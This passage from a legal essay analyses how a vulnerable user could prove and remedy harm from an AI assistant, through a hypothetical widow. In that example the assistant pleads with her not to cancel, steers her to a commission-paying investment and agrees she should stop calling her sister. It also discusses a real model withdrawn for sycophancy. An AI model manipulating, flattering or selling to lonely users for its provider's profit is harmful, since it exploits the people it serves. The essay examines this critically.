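In *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability* (2026), Goanta opposes tailoring legal protection to the individual. The argument concerns European consumer law and online platforms, but most of it also applies to assistants.

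Her first concern is that a broad idea of vulnerability could weaken protection for those who most need it. If anyone online can be vulnerable, the label no longer distinguishes children, people with addictions or people who struggle with technology. The layers described above can be added to special rules for such groups, so the two don't have to compete. But legislators have limited time, and a law to protect every lonely adult might well get more attention than one to help people with gambling addictions.

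She also argues that if obligations vary from person to person on the basis of opaque assessments, businesses can't know what the law requires of them and consumers can't know what protection they have. National courts would probably reach different answers. This is a serious problem for the middle layer. "Ask before agreeing with harsh self-criticism" is good advice for a designer, but it would be a poor basis for a fine if a court had to decide afterwards how sad a user had sounded. A rule about commissions is much easier to enforce.

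Goanta doubts that profiling can predict people's susceptibility well enough to justify legal consequences for individuals. The evidence on inferring loneliness from ordinary chats supports her doubt. Her objection is weaker when a user says they can't follow the figures, because the assistant then doesn't need to predict anything.

Finally, she warns that focusing on technology draws attention away from the people who use it to deceive, such as influencers who hide their paid advertisements. In Ruth's case, that would mean looking harder at the seller who paid for the investment recommendation. This is a fair point, but an assistant differs from a platform that carries other people's messages, because the provider's own system wrote the words that persuaded Ruth.

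Goanta would rather start with the "average consumer", the standard European courts use. In *Compass Banca*, the EU's Court of Justice already lowered its expectations of how diligent that person must be. If judges accepted that average consumers can be lonely and may respond to affection, they could condemn the assistant's plea to Ruth without finding out anything about her.

Universal protection can have a drawback, though, if it removes something many people value. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for flattery and that it featured in several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. The withdrawal protected vulnerable users whom no detector would have found. It also took the model away from people who liked it and had not been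 harmed, and some of the most attached users were presumably vulnerable too.

A general ban on affectionate conversation would have the same problem on a larger scale. Voinea and colleagues describe a 28-year-old woman called Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend and named him Leo. She said she didn't believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were. A ban would end that relationship to protect somebody else. Users who want blunt medical or financial advice would also lose out if providers made every answer cautious enough for the most fragile reader. Askell and colleagues compare a good assistant to a friend with a doctor's knowledge who talks frankly, and say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

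A narrower rule for all users avoids most of these drawbacks. On an ordinary evening, Leo can tell Ayrin that he misses her, because that is part of a story she chose, but he shouldn't say it when she is deciding whether to renew her subscription. The rule would still protect Ruth from the plea.

Anthropic's results suggest that less flattery for everyone would also have improved Ruth's conversation about her sister. But some users who complain about their families want sympathy and would find it tiring if the assistant questioned every remark. Asking only when there are signs like Ruth's would spare them most of these questions, and if the assistant is wrong about Ruth, she has only had to answer an unnecessary question.

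## How could a user prove the claim?

Ruth can open the app and show a judge what her assistant wrote. She would find it harder to show why it wrote that, because the provider holds most of the evidence, and harder still to show that she would have acted differently if she hadn't read it.

What a user must prove depends on the claim. For example, she doesn't have to prove that the other party knew she was vulnerable to establish unconscionability in Canada, and she can recover a secret commission from a fiduciary without proving a loss. The table shows what each claim might require.

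| What Ruth may have to show | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| She was vulnerable | Her messages, medical records, testimony from a clinician or her family | Mostly Ruth |
| The provider knew or should have known | Memory entries, classifier scores, human reviewers' notes | Provider |
| The assistant influenced her | Full chat logs, the model's hidden instructions and training objectives, experiments with sales messages | Both have the chats; the provider has the rest |
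| The influence caused her decision or her harm | Her earlier plans and habits, results from comparable users | Ruth for her habits, the provider for other users |
| She lost money or the provider gained it | Bank statements, the commission agreement | Ruth, the provider and the seller |

Claimants in older cases rarely had a record of the persuasion. Quinn and Heisler (2019), in *Undue Influence Updated*, a training course on elder abuse, explain that undue influence happens in private, so courts rely on circumstantial evidence. One of their examples is Mrs C., aged 75, who gave her neighbours $14,000 for a boat shortly after her husband died. Her friends and relatives said she had never been generous and never liked boats. Ruth could use similar evidence if she had kept her money in a savings account for thirty years before the assistant recommended a ten-year investment.

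Clinicians can testify too. In *People v. Brock* (2006), a Californian with an anxiety disorder lost $600,000 to a man who had become his driver and companion. A psychologist testified that the Californian had formed a dependent relationship, and a psychiatrist said his cognitive disorder was obvious to lay people, which bears on whether the companion knew about it. An appeals court overturned the companion's conviction because California's civil definition of undue influence was too vague for a criminal charge, but a civil court can still hear this kind of testimony. A clinician who first met Ruth a year after the sale would have to work out her earlier state from her chats, her medical records and what she said during the lawsuit.

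### How long the records last

Ruth would be wise to copy her chats before closing her account. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has security or legal reasons to keep them.

Memory is easier to lose because ChatGPT keeps updating its memory summary, so the version at the time of a trial may look quite different from the one on the night of the sale. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. ChatGPT can also list some of the sources behind a personalised reply, such as an old chat or a saved note, though the list may be incomplete. A screenshot of that list could be the only evidence Ruth has that ChatGPT used a particular note.

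Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days for ordinary deleted chats, but up to two years for chats that the company's systems flag as breaking its usage policy, and up to seven years for the classifier scores. A court could therefore end up with a score but no conversation to check it against. Talking about loneliness wouldn't normally break the policy, so Ruth probably couldn't count on either record existing.

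She would also want the provider's sales experiments and training records, which neither company's retention page covers. As soon as a dispute begins, her lawyer should ask the provider to preserve them. Under US federal rules, a judge can presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if a party destroyed it to keep it from the other side, so routine deletion doesn't qualify.

### Preserving, disclosing and sealing chats

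The main rulings on chat logs come from a copyright case that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The parties later agreed to end this duty from September 26, 2025, and to exclude requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. It says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it holds limited data from April to September 2025, so a chat that an American deleted that June may still exist.

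The order didn't settle whether the evidence had survived. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them.

The next dispute was about what OpenAI had to hand over. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes how OpenAI first offered a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, then proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant chats. Wang ordered the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. He held that she didn't have to choose the least burdensome method. He also thought users had a weaker privacy interest than people who had been secretly wiretapped, because the users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million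 logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

These rulings would help Ruth obtain evidence about other users, which she would need to show that the assistant treated lonely people differently, though if the provider ran the search, she would have to trust its choice of what was relevant. And a judge would probably refuse to order the provider to hand over millions of chats for a single $30,000 claim. Groups of claimants have a better chance. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits over ChatGPT and mental health in January 2026, partly so that the claimants could gather evidence jointly.

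OpenAI's privacy objection has some force. In its court papers, OpenAI (2025) called the order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a US district court. Removing names protects a person who asked for a recipe, but a widow who described her town, her illness and her sister's divorce might still be identifiable. The judges also relied on other safeguards, including a protective order limiting how the parties could use the logs.

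Evidence the two sides exchange usually stays private until someone files it with the court. On December 3, 2026, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and a US statute that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the statute applied to ChatGPT, and noted that no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. She allowed narrow redactions, such as for advice on making weapons.

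Much of that material was already public, and the case concerned eight killings, so a judge might protect more of Ruth's chats. The risk of publicity could still deter Ruth from suing. Her sister has no say in whether Ruth sues, and can't ask a court to protect her own secrets unless somebody tells her they are in the file.

People who didn't own the account may have trouble getting the chats. After Suzanne Adams's son killed her and himself, her estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI declined to give the estate his full chat history.

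### The standard and the burden

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil cases, the judge or jury only has to find the claim more likely than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, a preponderance of the evidence. Some claims require clear and convincing evidence, which is much more demanding, though courts don't give it a fixed percentage. Virginia requires it to overturn a will for undue influence, and California requires it for punitive damages. If a judge thought it 60% likely that the assistant's influence explained Ruth's investment, Ruth would win under the ordinary standard and lose under the higher one.

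The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the case. Ruth normally carries it, so she loses if the judge finds both accounts equally likely. A presumption like the one in *Etridge* leaves that burden with her but requires the provider to produce evidence. A stronger presumption would shift the whole burden to the provider, who would then lose if both accounts were equally likely.

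The ordinary standard of proof seems fairer for a claim that only seeks to undo a purchase. A higher standard would protect companies from doubtful accusations of exploitation, but the provider holds most of the evidence Ruth would need to meet it.

### Would she have done it anyway?

A provider can always argue that the user would have acted the same way without its assistant, much as OpenAI did in the Raine case. The provider could point out, for example, that widows renewed subscriptions, made poor investments and lost touch with relatives long before chatbots existed.

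In negligence, the claimant usually has to prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's carelessness. A claim of undue influence doesn't always require equivalent proof. In *UCB Corporate Services v Williams* (2002), England's Court of Appeal held that a wife could challenge a charge over her home even if she would have signed it anyway, because the wrongdoing had denied her a free and informed choice. Ruth would still have to show that the assistant influenced her, but she might not have to prove what she would otherwise have done.

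Results from other users can help to answer the question, but they often fall short of proving an individual claim. Suppose a provider tested its plea on lonely customers who tried to cancel, choosing at random who saw it. Without the plea, 20% renewed. With it, 30% did. The plea clearly works, but about 20 of every 30 people who renewed after seeing it would have renewed anyway:

share of renewals caused by the plea = (30% − 20%) ÷ 30% = 33%

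On those figures alone, Ruth would lose on the balance of probabilities. The plea would have to more than double the renewal rate to be the more likely explanation for any one renewal. If it raised the rate from 20% to 45%, the share of renewals it caused would be 56%. (These shares are minimums, since the plea may also have driven away some people who would have stayed.) A regulator could still use the same experiment, since it wouldn't need to prove anything about Ruth.

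Evidence about Ruth herself could change the result. She might have told a friend that morning that she had found a cheaper service, or written to the assistant, "I was going to leave until you said that."

### Replaying the conversation

Because an assistant is software, an expert can rerun part of a conversation under different conditions. In a counterfactual replay, the expert would restore the version of the model that Ruth used, its hidden instructions, its stored memory of her and the chat up to the disputed reply. The expert would have the model generate that reply a thousand times, then remove only the note about her loneliness and generate another thousand. Reviewers who didn't know which set each reply came from would count how many in each set recommended the investment.

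If 60% of the replies recommended it with the note and 20% without, the note very probably affected the reply Ruth read. The replay wouldn't show whether that reply changed her mind. It is also a better test of exploitation than of carelessness. If the assistant agreed just as often without the note that her sister would be better off without her calls, it hadn't exploited the note, but agreeing could still have been careless.

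Removing the vulnerability is also harder than deleting one line, because Ruth's grief runs through four months of messages and the model could infer her loneliness again from those. Removing all those messages would make it a different conversation. The expert can reliably test only one reply, because Ruth's next message answered the reply she actually received. To test later replies, the expert would have to simulate Ruth, and the result would depend on how gullible the expert made her.

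A single rerun also proves very little, because the same input can produce different replies. A gap between 12% and 8% could easily be due to chance with 100 replies from each version, but almost certainly not with 10,000. A provider might answer that the reply Ruth received was a one-in-a-thousand accident. That would weaken a claim that the provider targeted her, but a company with millions of users should expect such accidents.

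Model updates can make the replay impossible. By the time of the trial, the provider may have replaced the model, rewritten its instructions and changed how memory works, and a newer model's replies are weak evidence of how the older one behaved. Even the original model is of limited use without the memory it drew on that night.

Both sides can also choose excerpts that help their case. Ruth's lawyer might replay the most damning exchange, while the provider might replay one in which the assistant suggested she see friends. A court could reduce this problem by requiring the full log and having the experts agree on which replies to test before they see any results.

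### Comparing matched users

An expert could use a matched-group test to look for a pattern across many people. The expert might take 5,000 users whose records describe them as lonely and pair each with a user who isn't described that way but has a similar age, subscription and history, and asked a similar question in the same month. If the assistant recommended commission-earning products to 9% of the first group and 3% of the second, the provider would need to explain the difference.

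Many of the loneliness notes may be wrong, but that matters little for this test, which measures how the system treats people it has labelled lonely. The system can direct a sales pitch at someone it has mislabelled as easily as at someone it has labelled correctly. Mistakes matter more if the claimant wants to show that people who really are lonely suffered greater harm.

The groups could still differ in ways that the expert missed. For example, lonely users may ask vaguer questions that invite recommendations. An average can also hide a small group that the system treats very badly. Matching also requires personal details, some of which the provider would have to remove to protect privacy.

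Because of updates, a year of logs may contain replies from several models, so the expert has to match users by date. Someone who tries 20 ways of dividing the users will find about one "significant" difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and could present only that one. Even a difference between very large groups can't show why Ruth in particular got her reply, because replies vary randomly.

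An expert can avoid the privacy problem by using test accounts. The expert gives pairs of invented users identical requests but different stored notes, so any consistent difference in the responses must come from the notes. But an invented history is a poor substitute for four months of real conversation, and the expert can test only the models that are still available.

### The problem of hindsight

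After a user loses her savings, a note that she was lonely looks like an obvious warning, even if it was one of several million similar notes on the day of the sale, as it may have been. People are bad at ignoring what they know about the outcome. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24% of participants deciding in advance thought a city should pay for a flood precaution, while 57% of those told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to pay for it.

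OpenAI has raised this point in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The objection is strongest when the only warning was a weak score, and weaker when a person reviewed the case. In a suit described in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's safety system deactivated a man's account and that an employee restored it the next day, although the logs contained the names of people he was targeting. If that is true, the reviewer's notes would show what the company knew at the time, without relying on hindsight.

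To limit hindsight bias, a court should ask what information the system had at the time and how many other users with the same signs came to no harm. The provider can usually supply both, which is another reason to make it produce its records.

### A presumption for assistants

The usual presumption of undue influence might require Ruth to show that she trusted the assistant with her finances. A presumption written for assistants could drop that requirement, since the same system with the same memory discusses her feelings and her money. In return, it should require more proof of risk. Ruth would have to establish four basic facts:

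- She had confided in the assistant, or relied on its advice, over a sustained period.
- She was vulnerable at the time of the transaction.
- The assistant proposed or urged the transaction, and the provider stood to profit from it.
- The transaction was large for her means, and her earlier plans and habits don't explain it.

The court would then presume that the transaction resulted from the assistant's influence rather than Ruth's independent judgment. She could prove her vulnerability from her own messages, her doctor or her family, so a provider would gain nothing by discarding its notes. If nothing in her messages or behavior had revealed her vulnerability, the provider could say so in rebuttal.

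The provider could also show that Ruth had settled on the investment before the assistant mentioned it, or that she had taken properly independent advice. A replay in which the assistant gave the same recommendation without the note could support the provider's case, but it wouldn't prove that Ruth decided freely. The court shouldn't penalise a provider for deleting chats at a user's request, but it also shouldn't accept a bare assurance that the missing records were harmless as rebuttal.

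Only the burden of producing evidence should shift to the provider. The main reason for the presumption is that the provider holds the records, and that reason largely disappears once it has produced them. If the whole burden shifted, the provider would lose whenever the evidence on causation was evenly balanced, which could happen often when a distressed person makes a decision she might have made anyway.

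A warning screen should be enough for a small purchase. For a large one, it would show at most that Ruth understood the deal, which wasn't enough in *Hammond v Osborn*. A screen saying that the assistant "can make mistakes" wouldn't even tell her about the commission. Providers would like a screen to be enough for any purchase, because screens are cheap and treat every adult alike, and the provider can prove that Ruth saw one.

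A screen that disclosed the commission and the lock-up and delayed the sale by a day would be better evidence, and the provider could support it with data. If 15% of buyers drop out after seeing the screen, it evidently makes some people reconsider. If almost nobody drops out, either the product suits nearly everyone or people are clicking through without reading, and the provider would have to show which.

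### Ruth's three events

| Basic fact | Renewal | Investment | Sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained reliance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant urged it and provider profited | Yes, $240 | Yes, $600 | No direct profit |
| Large and out of character | No, too small | Yes, if it took most of her savings | No transaction |
| Does the presumption apply? | No | Yes | No |

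For the renewal, Ruth would have to prove everything herself. Her chat log shows the plea, but it would be hard to show that the plea changed her mind, and few people would pay an expert to replay the conversation when only $240 is at stake. A regulator would have a much easier case if it obtained the provider's sales experiments.

The presumption matters most for the investment. Ruth could establish the basic facts with her chats, her bank statements and the commission agreement, and the provider would then probably lose unless it produced its records. The provider could still win if, for example, Ruth had asked her bank about the same product in January, before the assistant raised it, because a judge might well conclude that she had made up her own mind.

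Extending the presumption to the sister would hold providers responsible for almost any family rift that a lonely user had discussed with an assistant. Ruth would have to prove negligence in the ordinary way, and her depression complicates the evidence, because depressed people often withdraw from others. Phone records would help if she had called her sister every Sunday for years and stopped the week after the conversation, but they would weaken her case if the calls had been dwindling since the funeral. Her best evidence might be a message from the following Sunday, written before she had any thought of suing, telling the assistant that she hadn't phoned because it had agreed with her.

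## What remedies would fit?

If Ruth wins a claim, a court can cancel a purchase, make the provider pay for her loss, take away its gain or order it to change the assistant. Money remedies work fairly well for her investment but are hardly worth pursuing for a $240 renewal. To protect other users, a court or regulator has to make the provider change how it runs its system.

### Undoing a purchase

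Rescission undoes a contract and returns each side to its earlier position. Ruth would get her money back, but she would have to return what she received or pay for it.

If Ruth rescinds the renewal after three months, the provider owes her $240, but she can't return three months of conversation. Tamblyn explains in *Separating Rescission and Restitution* that the common law traditionally required the return of the thing itself, while equity accepts money in its place. A judge could therefore deduct three months at $20 and award her $180. Ruth might argue for more, since she had been trying to cancel and presumably valued the service at less than its price.

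Tamblyn would cancel the contract first and settle the payments separately. When courts treat both as one step, a claimant who can't return what she received may stay bound by a contract the other side obtained improperly. Under his approach, Ruth would be released from the remaining nine months even if nobody could value the first three.

Suppose the investment has fallen from $30,000 to $24,000. If Ruth can rescind against the seller, she returns the product and gets back $30,000, so the seller bears the $6,000 loss. Rescission also frees her from the ten-year lock-up, which a payment from the provider could not do. The main obstacle is still what the seller knew about the provider's influence. A seller that had seen how the assistant courted lonely customers would struggle to defend the sale, but one that had only paid for a recommendation might keep it.

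Judges can also divide a loss. In 1990 Charles Cheese put £43,000, all his money, towards an £83,000 house that his great-nephew was buying, in return for the right to live there for life. A judge later set the arrangement aside for undue influence, but the house sold for only £55,400. *Transaction loss shared* (Magrath, 1993) reports that the two men had to share the loss in the proportions they had paid, 43 to 40, so Cheese was entitled to about £28,700. Sharing the loss suited two relatives who had bought a house together. Ruth and the seller made no joint purchase, so she has a better claim to the full $30,000.

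Australian courts can undo part of a contract. In *Vadasz v Pioneer Concrete* (1995), a creditor told a man that his guarantee covered only future debts, when it covered past ones too. The High Court of Australia cancelled his liability for the past debts and held him to the rest. If Ruth had always meant to invest $5,000, an Australian judge might undo only the other $25,000. She would keep a holding now worth $4,000 and so lose $1,000. English courts rescind all of a contract or none of it, so rescission there would return her full $30,000. The Australian result seems fairer to a seller that behaved reasonably, but the judge has to work out what Ruth would have bought without the assistant.

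### Delay, spent money and innocent buyers

Ruth can lose the right to rescind by waiting, as Miss Allcard did. If she learns the facts and carries on with the contract, a court may also find that she affirmed it, meaning she chose to keep it. Neither argument should count for much while she still talks to the assistant every night, because she may still be under its influence. Both would be stronger if she learned of the commission in January, stopped using the assistant and sued only after the market fell in September, because she would have been waiting to see how the market moved while the seller bore the risk.

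Someone who received money in good faith may have changed position by spending it. Suppose the assistant had persuaded Ruth to give $5,000 to a charity that knew nothing of its influence. If the charity had already spent $3,000 on a project it wouldn't otherwise have run, it might have to return only $2,000. Tamblyn thinks affirmation and changed position cover the cases where delay matters, so courts could stop treating delay as a separate bar.

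Innocent buyers get more protection. Suppose Ruth had sold her husband's watch to the provider's resale business, which then sold it to an unsuspecting collector. She couldn't take the watch back from the collector, but according to Page's *The Law of Contracts*, an old American treatise, she could recover its value from whoever had influenced her.

### Compensation or the commission

If the sale stands, Ruth will want money from the provider. Undue influence alone is a poor basis for that claim, since Page describes rescission as ordinarily the only remedy for it. She would need to show a further wrong, such as careless advice or disloyalty by a fiduciary.

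For disloyalty, a court can award equitable compensation, which aims to put Ruth where she would have been if the provider had done its duty. On the simplest view, that means paying her $6,000. If she would otherwise have left the money in a savings account at 4%, her loss after a year would be $7,200. The provider might blame the market, but a falling market didn't excuse the accountant in *Hodgkinson*.

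Disgorgement would make the provider hand over its $600 commission, even if Ruth lost nothing. The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025) shows that this remedy is strict but can be hard to obtain. Three customers had bought cars on credit without knowing, or without being told clearly, that the lenders were paying the dealers commission. The judges confirmed that a customer doesn't have to prove a loss to recover a secret commission from the company that paid it, and that partial disclosure is no defence.

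However, the rule applies only if the recipient owed the customer a fiduciary duty of loyalty, and the court held that trust and dependence don't create that duty by themselves. The dealers were openly selling cars for their own profit, so the customers lost on this point. So in England, Ruth could probably claim the $600 from either the provider or the seller if the assistant had undertaken to choose a product for her, but four months of warm conversation wouldn't be enough.

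One of the three customers still recovered a sum equal to the commission, because a consumer credit statute lets courts correct unfair relationships between lenders and borrowers. Proskauer, a law firm, identifies the undisclosed commission as the deciding factor. It was 55% of the charge for credit, whereas Ruth's $600 is 2% of what she invested. The statute doesn't cover investments like hers, but lawmakers could write a similar one for paid recommendations by assistants. Users would then not have to prove that the provider was a fiduciary.

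Ruth may have to choose between claiming her $6,000 loss and claiming the $600 payment. In *Mahesan* (1979), a housing society's employee took a secret payment for helping a land dealer overcharge the society. On appeal from Malaysia, the Privy Council held that the society could claim the payment or its loss, but not both. A seller usually builds such a payment into its price. If Ruth's seller did, her $6,000 loss already includes the $600, and awarding both would pay her twice. She would choose the $6,000. If the investment had risen to $33,000, she would have no loss to claim and would take the $600.

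In England, at least, a claimant can get both rescission and the commission. In *Logicrose v Southend United Football Club* (1988), a judge let the club cancel a deal and also claim the secret payment its chairman had arranged. On that approach, Ruth could receive $30,600. The $600 beyond what she started with is a windfall, but leaving it with the provider would reward disloyalty.

| Remedy | Who pays | Sum | What could defeat it |
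|---|---|---|---|
| Rescission of the renewal after three months | Provider | $180 to $240 | Continued use after learning the facts |
| Rescission of the investment | Seller | $30,000, in return for a product worth $24,000 | A seller that neither knew nor should have known of the influence |
| Partial rescission, if she wanted to invest $5,000 anyway | Seller | $25,000, in return for five-sixths of the product | The same, or an English court |
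| Compensation | Provider | $6,000 | No breach of duty, or no loss |
| Disgorgement | Provider | $600 | No fiduciary duty, or her informed consent |

### Damages for depression

Ruth has no contract to rescind in the case of her sister, so she would have to prove negligence, including a kind of injury that courts compensate.

For purely psychological harm, English and Australian judges generally require a recognised psychiatric illness. Canada's highest court relaxed this requirement in *Saadati v Moorhead* (2017), where it accepted serious and prolonged mental disturbance without a diagnosis. Ruth's depression would probably satisfy either test, but a few weeks of missing her sister wouldn't.

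A provider could also argue that the assistant's reply would not have harmed a sturdier person. In New South Wales, a defendant generally owes a duty to prevent mental harm only if it should have foreseen that a person of normal fortitude might become ill. But the statute lets the court consider what the defendant knew, or ought to have known, about the claimant's own fortitude. The note that Ruth felt like a burden could therefore help establish that the provider owed her a duty.

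Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, also proposes product liability. On this view, a companion designed to encourage dependence could be defective, and a company that knows its product harms vulnerable users should at least warn them. A warning would do little for Ruth, who might read it in her first week and form the attachment over the next four months. The design claim fits her case better, if she can overcome the objection that she is really suing over an opinion.

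Damages would cover only the harm the provider caused. If a year of treatment cost $8,000 and the judge found that Ruth would have needed half of it anyway, she would recover $4,000 for treatment, plus an amount for her suffering. Living claimants are suing over more serious injuries. In July 2026 Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, announced a case against OpenAI on behalf of Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt.

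### Ordering a company to change the assistant

A court can award damages or issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, from tobacco and opioid settlements to orders by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. They concluded that damages alone rarely change a profitable practice because large companies can absorb them. For example, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children, less than the company's average daily revenue.

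Half of the report's eight authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing chatbot companies, so their support for strong orders isn't surprising. They also reason mostly from other industries. Still, several of their proposals fit Ruth's case closely:

- **Banned features.** A court could prohibit replies that use emotional manipulation to prolong use, and extend the ban to pleas at cancellation.
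- **Memory limits.** It could restrict how the assistant stores, separates and uses memories, for example by keeping them away from sales.
- **Staff incentives.** Opioid settlements ended pay schemes that rewarded higher sales. A similar order could stop a provider from paying bonuses for late-night use.

Chapman and colleagues reject remedies that depend mainly on users' consent, because people stop reading consent requests when companies make them too often. They also leave out staff training, which they say hasn't led to structural change.

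Orders about training objectives are harder to write. A judge would do better to set a result that an auditor can measure than to ban flattery or prescribe a technical fix. For instance, the order could require the assistant to recommend commission-earning products no more often to users with loneliness notes than to similar users without them. Nobody could say when a company had complied with a ban on flattery, and some of the obvious technical fixes that Williams and colleagues tried made their model worse.

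An independent monitor would then check compliance. Chapman and colleagues want the monitor to inspect records, interview employees and supervise audits timed to the company's product cycle. The timing matters because an assistant may change several times a year. They acknowledge that monitors of American police departments have had uneven results.

They would also require "universal holdout experiments", in which a company exempts a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and compares them with everyone else. Companies have been cutting research into harm because plaintiffs use it as evidence, so making the experiment compulsory would reduce the advantage of avoiding such research. To protect people like Ruth, the company would also have to report results for vulnerable users separately. It could identify them by asking volunteers to answer a loneliness questionnaire, so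 that it needn't label everyone else.

A large settlement between Meta and a group of states will test some of this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* says that the settlement binds the company to new protections for young users, but that important decisions about how to implement and evaluate them have yet to be made.

### Deleting profiles and models

A court could order the provider to delete its inferred profile of Ruth. The order would have to cover classifier scores and automatic summaries as well as the saved note, and bar the system from rebuilding them. Otherwise the system could infer her loneliness again from old chats. She might want to keep what she told the assistant about her husband, so the order should let her choose what to delete. Her lawyer should copy everything before the deletion, because the profile is also evidence.

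The FTC has gone further and made companies delete models. Mintz (2024), a law firm, traces this remedy to the 2019 Cambridge Analytica case, in which the agency ordered the deletion of algorithms derived from illegally collected Facebook data. In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo app, 90 days to destroy any models developed with illegally collected user data. A later order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial images and the algorithms built from them. A company that only pays a fine can keep using what it built. Experts consider deletion effective because it disrupts a company's business model, CyberScoop reported.

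The legal basis for deletion orders is less secure than this record suggests. The FTC obtained most of them through settlements, and the lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that it can often get terms by agreement that a court might not grant. The agency also seems less keen on deletion now. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". The agency's settlements with OkCupid and Disney required no deletion. A regulator also can't easily confirm that a company has destroyed every copy of the data and every model derived from it.

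Model deletion suits a case where the provider trained on private conversations without valid permission. It suits Ruth's complaint less well, since the provider may have obtained her words lawfully and then misused them. Destroying a general model because of one sales practice would also take it away from millions of people it hadn't harmed. A court could instead order the deletion of a smaller component, such as a system that picks the best moment for an offer.

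### Taking away an assistant someone relies on

Deleting or closing an assistant can hurt the people the remedy is meant to protect, as some Replika users' distress in 2023 showed. Before ordering either, a court should ask whether the provider can remove the harmful feature and leave the rest running. Ruth's provider, for example, can stop taking commissions without ending her nightly conversations.

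If a service has to close, users need notice, a copy of their chats and help finding other support. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, *An Update on Character.ai* linked to a page of support resources, which is a start but doesn't prepare users for the loss. A longer transition without sales offers seems sensible, though there is little evidence on whether people cope better when an assistant withdraws gradually. Chapman and colleagues favour letting users take their data elsewhere, which could soften the loss but would also give another company the record of Ruth's weaknesses.

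Character.AI's users face this trade-off now. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer, Smirks and Pangs, that has bid more than $32 million and plans to keep the platform open. If the court approves the sale, adults will keep their characters and chat histories, but a company they didn't choose will hold that data. Accounts of users under 18 won't transfer. That protects their privacy, but any who are still attached to a character will lose that character.

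### Small losses and arbitration

Few people will sue over $240, and American courts usually enforce terms that send customers to private arbitration and stop them from joining a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple challenged a charge of about $30 on a phone deal advertised as free, and the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against such terms. Arbitration would keep Ruth's chats out of public court files, which she might prefer, but it would also keep other users from learning about the practice.

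A collective claim can solve a problem of proof as well as cost. Suppose 100,000 customers try to cancel, and a plea raises renewals from 20% to 30%. The 10,000 extra renewals bring in $2.4 million. A court could take that money from the provider and divide it equally among the 30,000 customers who renewed, $80 each, without deciding which of them the plea had persuaded. Customers who would have renewed anyway would get money they had no individual right to, and those the plea persuaded would get less than they lost, but that seems better than letting the provider keep the money.

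Statutory damages fix a minimum award, so users don't have to put a price on their distress. SB 243's $1,000 per violation probably doesn't apply to the plea, but if it did, Ruth would have a reason to sue. Awarding the same sum to all 100,000 customers would come to $100 million, over 40 times the provider's gain, so lawmakers may want a cap for class actions.

A customer's arbitration clause doesn't bind regulators, because they never agreed to it. They can also seek civil penalties, which go to the government. If regulators catch only one such practice in ten, a penalty equal to the $2.4 million gain would leave misconduct profitable on average, and it would take a penalty of $24 million to remove the incentive. Bigwood and colleagues note that Australian consumer law already offers civil penalties, injunctions and compensation orders for unconscionable conduct, whereas equity mainly offers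 rescission. The FTC is in a weaker position because in 2021 the US Supreme Court took away its main shortcut to recovering money for consumers.

A redress scheme can pay people who never sue. After *Hopcraft*, Britain's financial regulator proposed one for car loans made between 2007 and 2024, as RPC's *The boundaries of bribery* describes. A similar scheme would suit commissions on assistants' recommendations because the provider already has a record of every payment.

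### When the provider can't pay

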